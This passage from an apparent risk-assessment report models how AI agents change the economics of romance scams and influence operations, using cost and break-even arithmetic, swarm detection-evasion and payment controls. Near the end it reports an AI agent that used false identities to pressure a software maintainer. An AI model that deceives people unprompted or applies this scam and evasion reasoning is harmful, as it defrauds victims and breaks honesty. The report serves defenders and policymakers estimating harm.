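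Chainalysis may already have data for a similar test of AI tools, because every cryptocurrency payment to a vendor has a date. It could compare each scam's takings before and after its first purchase with the takings of scams of the same size that bought later. The main difficulty is that a scam may buy AI tools because it is already growing, so the comparison needs two groups that were growing at the same rate before the purchase.

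Takings per worker would help to show whether agents replace labour, but they can mislead an analyst who doesn't also have total takings and staff numbers. If an organisation with 200 staff and $8 million in takings replaced half its staff with agents, takings per worker could double from $40,000 to $80,000 even though victims lost the same amount as before.

Account closures could provide evidence about substitution. An AI company knows when it closed a scam organisation's accounts, and Chainalysis has identified the cryptocurrency wallets of some compounds. Together they could track the organisation's takings after the closure. If these fell by $30,000 a week and recovered after four weeks, the closure would have saved victims about $120,000, and the recovery would suggest that the organisation had found a replacement about as good. They would have to allow for a delay, since a conversation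 that ends in a payment this week may have started six weeks ago. They would also learn only about organisations that the company was able to catch.

A cruder test is how much scam payments drop over holidays. Burns Koven reports that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, presumably because many of the people who run them take time off. Agents don't need holidays, so the drop should shrink if agents take over the conversations. It might not disappear, because the specialists and money launderers may still be away.

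## Deciding whether agents cut costs or create a new class of threat

A bank that faces more of the same fraud can hire more investigators and run its usual checks more often. That may not help if agents let people commit fraud that those checks can't catch. It therefore helps to ask whether agents make an old crime cheaper or create a new class of threat, separately from how much harm they add. The answer is a poor guide to severity, since a cheaper version of a common fraud can easily cost victims more than a new but rare one.

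### Four tests

Relative to a stated baseline, an agent creates a new class of threat if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes:

- Is the result out of the baseline offender's reach at any realistic budget?
- Do people offend who would otherwise not have done so?
- Do new kinds of victim become worth pursuing?
- Does a defence that relied on human limits stop working?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw similar distinctions for cyberattacks. They list lower costs, larger scale, easier entry and evasion of defences as reasons for criminals to adopt a tool, and new methods and a broader base of attackers as reasons to expect worse harm. They see little new in AI-written phishing emails, because people could already write them and a newcomer would still need the skills and infrastructure for the rest of the operation. This argument would not apply to an agent that also handled the rest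 of the operation.

A "realistic budget" has to account for staffing and secrecy as well as money. Suppose a government wants a private 14-minute conversation with each of another country's 30 million voters. The conversations would take seven million hours and cost $105 million at $15 an hour. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reports that campaigns and their backers spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, so a rich state could afford this. But finishing within six weeks would take about 29,000 people working full time, and hiding an operation of that size would be very hard. A covert operation therefore probably couldn't do this with human staff, even with enough money.

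Defences can weaken without failing. If a dating app's checks used to catch 60% of scam profiles, the app needs to improve them if they now catch 50%, but it needs different checks if they now catch 5%. An analyst should decide what counts as failure before looking at the results.

### How lower costs bring in new victims

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats a scammer's choice of target as an investment. Pursuing someone costs money, mostly in labour, and only some people pay. Let C be the cost of pursuing one target, V the amount a victim loses, and d the share of targets who would pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable if

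d > C / V

(Herley writes the right-hand side as C/(G + C), where G is the gain after subtracting the cost of the attack. Since V = G + C, the two are the same.)

If a scam gains $2,000 per victim and costs $20 per target, at least 1% of targets have to pay for it to break even. At $1 per target, 0.05% is enough. Pursuing 1,000 people in a group where one in 500 would pay brings in $4,000. The scammer loses $16,000 at $20 per target but makes $3,000 at $1 per target.

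Real scammers don't pursue everyone, and most of Herley's paper concerns how selective they should be. Say that only 2,000 people in a country of 200 million would fall for a particular scam. The scammer can't identify them, but if he compares one of them with someone who wouldn't pay, he picks the right one 90% of the time. Herley's model, which assumes that the scammer's scores for each group follow a bell curve, then gives the most profitable strategy at each cost:

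| | $20 per target | $1 per target |
|---|---|---|
| People pursued | about 240 | about 218,000 |
| Victims | 4 | 210 |
| Profit | about $2,500 | about $200,000 |

Cutting the cost per target from $20 to $1 increases the number of victims by a factor of more than 50. At $20, the scam would barely make enough money to justify inventing it, so the 2,000 people are safe because they are so rare, but at $1 it is a decent business. A lower cost can therefore become a difference in kind for the victims, even if the agent says nothing that a person couldn't have said.

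Lower costs also help newcomers, who may run out of money before they find a victim. A scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 per target can try 500 people. If one in 1,000 pays, he has about a 60% chance of finding no victim. At $1 per target he can try 10,000 people, and that chance falls below 0.01%.

Agents also make it cheaper to learn whom to target. According to Herley, a scammer whose scam has few potential victims must be very good at picking targets to make a profit, but he can only become good by finding many victims. An agent that approaches large numbers of people cheaply might help him find enough victims to learn from. A large organisation with years of records needs this help less.

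Herley argues that scammers say they are from Nigeria because an absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes a lot of work, so the scammer wants replies only from people likely to pay. If an agent could answer everyone cheaply, the scammer would have less reason to put off sceptical people and could tell a more plausible story. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on success rates, and that most of these emails might come from newcomers who rarely succeed. This is a fair objection to his explanation of the emails, but the break-even formula doesn't depend on that explanation.

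### Attention, payments and laundering

C covers everything the offender spends on a target, and an agent may reduce only part of it. If accounts and other expenses come to $10 per target whether a person or an agent runs the conversation, then cutting the cost of conversation from $20 to $1 lowers the total from $30 to $11. The share of targets who have to pay for the scam to break even falls from 1.5% to 0.55%, less than a threefold drop.

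Payment controls reduce the share of targets who yield money. In Herley's model, a target is worth pursuing only if the scammer can actually get the money, so a stolen banking password counts as a failure if he can't make an irreversible transfer. Suppose 0.1% of a group would pay and banks block nine in ten payments. The share whose payments go through falls to 0.01%, and pursuing the whole group loses money even at $1 per target. Payment controls also hurt a selective scammer. If his cost per target and the share whose payments go through both fall tenfold, he should be about as selective as before, but he will find only a tenth as many victims.

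The scammer also has to launder what he takes. Herley points out that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts. If the scammer's mules can handle only 50 payments a year, he will probably pick the richest 50 of his 210 willing victims, and poorer people may be no more at risk than they were before he used agents.

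Low costs would also attract other scammers to the same 2,000 people. These people can lose their savings only once, and they may stop replying if ten strangers write to them every week.

### Where the verdict changes

The next table applies the four tests to a commercial agent that can hold a six-week romance-baiting conversation for $9. Based on the earlier estimates, the same conversation costs $36 with a worker who doesn't use AI, $24 with one who does, and about $6 with an open-weight agent. The organisation has 174 people handling conversations, and each can manage 20 at a time without AI or 30 with it. The lone fraudster has $50,000. A "yes" means the commercial agent does something new relative to the baseline.

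| Test | Existing staff without AI | Assisted operators | Open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 5,000 simultaneous conversations out of the organisation's reach? | No, it needs 76 more staff | No, it has enough staff | No |
| Can a lone fraudster now run 5,000 conversations? | Yes, staff would cost $180,000 | Yes, staff would cost $120,000 | No, he could already do it for $30,000 |
| Do people who speak a language the staff don't know become targets? | Yes | No, AI tools translate | No |
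| Does a group in which 1% would lose $2,000 become worth pursuing? | Yes, staff need 1.8% | Yes, staff need 1.2% | No, the agent needs only 0.3% |
| Do raids on buildings stop working against the conversations? | Yes | Yes | No, they had already stopped working |

Every "yes" becomes a "no" in the last column, so someone who calls agents a new class of threat and a company that says its own agent adds nothing new could both be right. Assisted operators change the answer only in the language row, because AI tools help staff write but don't remove the need for staff.

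The last column assumes that the offender can and would use an open-weight agent. For a lone fraudster who can't set one up, the second row would be "yes" in every column. The verdict would also change if only the commercial agent could remember its story for more than two weeks, at least until open-weight models caught up.

Even if the answer is "yes" for the lone fraudster, he might steal less than 5,000 conversations suggest. If 4% of the targets were willing to invest, he would have 200 victims to guide through payment, but the trained specialist in the earlier example could handle only 100 a year.

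### Personas that adapt together

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) makes the boldest claim that AI agents create a new class of influence operation. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. One person might run thousands of these personas. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

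Much of what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe is an improvement in speed and cost. Their strongest argument for a difference in kind concerns false consensus. When many people seem to have reached the same view independently, others take that as evidence for it, and a swarm of AI agents could fake that independence in several communities at once. But 500 assisted operators with ten personas each could also run 5,000 varied, responsive accounts, and a large state could afford to pay them. Compared with that baseline, a swarm adds a new capability mainly for smaller groups, or for states that could not keep an operation with 500 employees secret.

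They also expect swarms to evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour. Compared with unaided staff, who often copy and paste to save time, this would pass the test about defences. But an assisted operator can already ask a chatbot for 50 versions of a message, so part of the effect doesn't require autonomy.

The need for an audience would limit another claimed advantage of swarms, that they might run millions of small experiments and quickly spread whichever messages work best. To reliably detect whether a new wording raises the share of readers who respond from 1% to 1.2%, a swarm would have to show each version to about 43,000 people. A million such tests would need about 86 billion views. Larger differences take far fewer views to detect, but the swarm would still have to compete for those views.

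Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present the harms as conditional on things like platform design and moderation. Evidence of real swarms is still missing. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They set out four levels of capability:

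1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of AI-supported personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents change messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

Assisted operators cover the lowest level and most of the next, so evidence for a new class of threat has to come from agents that adapt with little supervision. A large number of AI-written posts isn't enough to show one. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect combined human and AI operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement. They also cite experiments in which small open-weight models cheaply produced short political posts in the voice of a given persona on ordinary computers. Nobody has tested those models in a real campaign,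 but the results suggest a commercial model may add little to the writing.

The answer could also vary by language. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which hinders an autonomous campaign, but automated moderation also works worse in those languages. An operation that hired a few local speakers could make up for the model's weakness and still benefit from the weaker moderation.

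### The case that distribution and demand are the limits

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that generative AI has so far lowered the cost of disinformation without adding new capabilities. They also argue that getting false content in front of people costs far more than making it. Their example is a crude fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. A digital artist could have made a better one in ten minutes. The fake spread because the account that posted it had a verification badge and several large verified accounts shared it.

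Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, add that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Cheaper production doesn't give people more time to read it. Plenty is already available for free, most of it goes unnoticed, and a small group of very active users consumes most of the rest.

The record of political campaigns supports them. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, which estimated that advertising and personal contact have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another study showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with very little effect. The tests of personal contact are especially relevant here. AI shifted opinions on an unfamiliar policy by 13 points in a paid study, but people who talk to voters for a living have found it much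 harder to change whom they vote for.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with videos, including real campaign ads, that argue for the same policies, such as cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Overall, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos. After adding the cost of reaching voters, the researchers estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for conventional methods. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade between 13,500 and 20,800 people instead of 10,000, which is a useful saving rather than a new class of threat. The researchers also found conventional campaigns much easier to expand. Newer models might be more persuasive than the ones tested, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but campaigns would still have to get voters to start a conversation.

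Both sides cite the same study of the Internet Research Agency, which found no measurable effect on Americans' attitudes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues take it as an example of the limits of human-run operations that AI could help overcome. Kapoor and Narayanan take it as a sign that people exaggerate how persuasive online disinformation is. The study can't settle this because it didn't compare the human-run operation with an AI-run one. An experiment could show people the same claim from one account, from many accounts that repeat it word for word, or from many accounts that answer objections in their own style. If the adaptive accounts changed no more minds than the single one, the argument about false consensus would be much weaker.

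The sceptics' argument is much weaker for scams, as they partly acknowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan describe real-time voice cloning as a new capability compared with earlier tools, and note that scams can do harm without reaching many people. By 2026 assisted operators can clone voices too, so an agent that does so isn't new relative to them. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that AI could form relationships with people at scale and then mislead them. An agent has since won more trust than human partners in a seven-day trial. Making a scam profitable also requires persuading far fewer people than swinging most elections. If each target costs $1 and each victim pays $2,000, the scammer profits when one target in 1,000 pays, even if the other 999 are as hard to persuade as the sceptics say.

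### No compound to raid and fewer people to testify

An organisation whose agents handle the conversations doesn't need a guarded building full of workers. Police who found its servers might interrupt it for a day, until it rented others. Its specialists and launderers could work from different countries. This seems to differ from both human baselines, since even assisted operators need a workplace, but arrests can still disrupt the organisation. If ten specialists bring in $8 million a year between them, arresting one interrupts about $800,000 of that, whether people or agents handled the earlier conversations.

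An operation with fewer staff also has fewer potential witnesses. In the division of about 300 people that researchers mapped in Myanmar, all but 39 worked on finding victims and building trust. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance per year of giving useful evidence to the police. The chance that at least one person does so is 95% with 300 people and 32% with 39. The real gap might be wider, because coerced workers have more reason to talk than well-paid managers do, but evidence from a launderer is probably more useful than evidence from a typist.

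If an agent runs on a commercial service, the company may have records of its conversations and can give them to investigators. An open-weight agent on the offender's own computer leaves no such records with an outside company, so a commercial agent could make prosecution easier relative to the open-weight baseline. This effect on policing is still a forecast, because none of the insiders interviewed about scam compounds described an organisation that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

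### When nobody intends the deception

All three baselines assume an offender who wants money or influence and would look for another way to get it. But an agent might also deceive people without being asked, for instance because deception helps it finish an ordinary task. In August 2026, AISI reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that marginal risk applies somewhat differently to loss-of-control scenarios, because they have no baseline in the usual sense.

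Substitution works differently when a model deceives people unprompted. Scammers who lose access to a model may switch to another one, but here there is no offender to switch. If a company withdraws the model, its customers may still replace it because they want the ordinary work done.

When an agent deceives people while doing ordinary jobs, the baseline is whatever its customers would have used instead. Suppose an agent does a million such jobs a year and deceives someone in 20 of them. If customers would otherwise use an open-weight agent that deceives someone in 15, the marginal harm is five incidents a year. If they would otherwise employ people who deceive someone in five, it is 15. If nobody would have done the jobs, it is 20. The other tools available to scammers are irrelevant to this comparison, but a company could defend its agent by citing the other agents available to its customers,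 provided it knows how often those agents deceive people.

The test about defences is the most useful of the four here. Fraud investigators often follow the money to find out who gained. An agent that lied to complete a task may leave no money trail, and the person who set the task may not know about the lie.

### A form for reporting a finding

A report should let readers find the baseline they need and check the claim later. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong, whereas anyone can compare a predicted tenfold increase with what happens. Its researchers ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The same entries would suit an estimate for scams. In this example, all the figures are invented:

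| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | An organisation takes more money from people in one country if agents on a commercial model handle its conversations. |
| Date | Tools available on 31 December 2026; losses during 2027 |
| Offender | A romance-baiting organisation with 200 staff, including ten specialists and its own programmers |
| Result against existing staff without AI | $2 million more (range $0.5 million to $3.5 million). New class of threat: raids on buildings no longer stop the conversations. |
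| Result against assisted operators | $1 million more (range −$0.3 million to $2.2 million). New class of threat, for the same reason. |
| Result against an open-weight agent | $0.2 million more (range −$0.6 million to $1 million). No new class of threat. |
| Confidence in each range | 80% |
| What would reverse the finding | A trial in which assisted operators take as much per month as the agent; an open-weight agent that can't sustain a six-week conversation; raids in 2027 that cut takings as much as they did in 2026 |

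The last entry should list possible observations and the result each would change. The trial would remove the $1 million gain over assisted operators but would not change the conclusion about raids. If the open-weight agent failed, the $0.2 million figure would rise, perhaps to as much as $1 million if the organisation went back to assisted operators. If raids still worked, the only reason given for calling the agent a new class of threat would no longer hold, but the dollar figures would stay the same.
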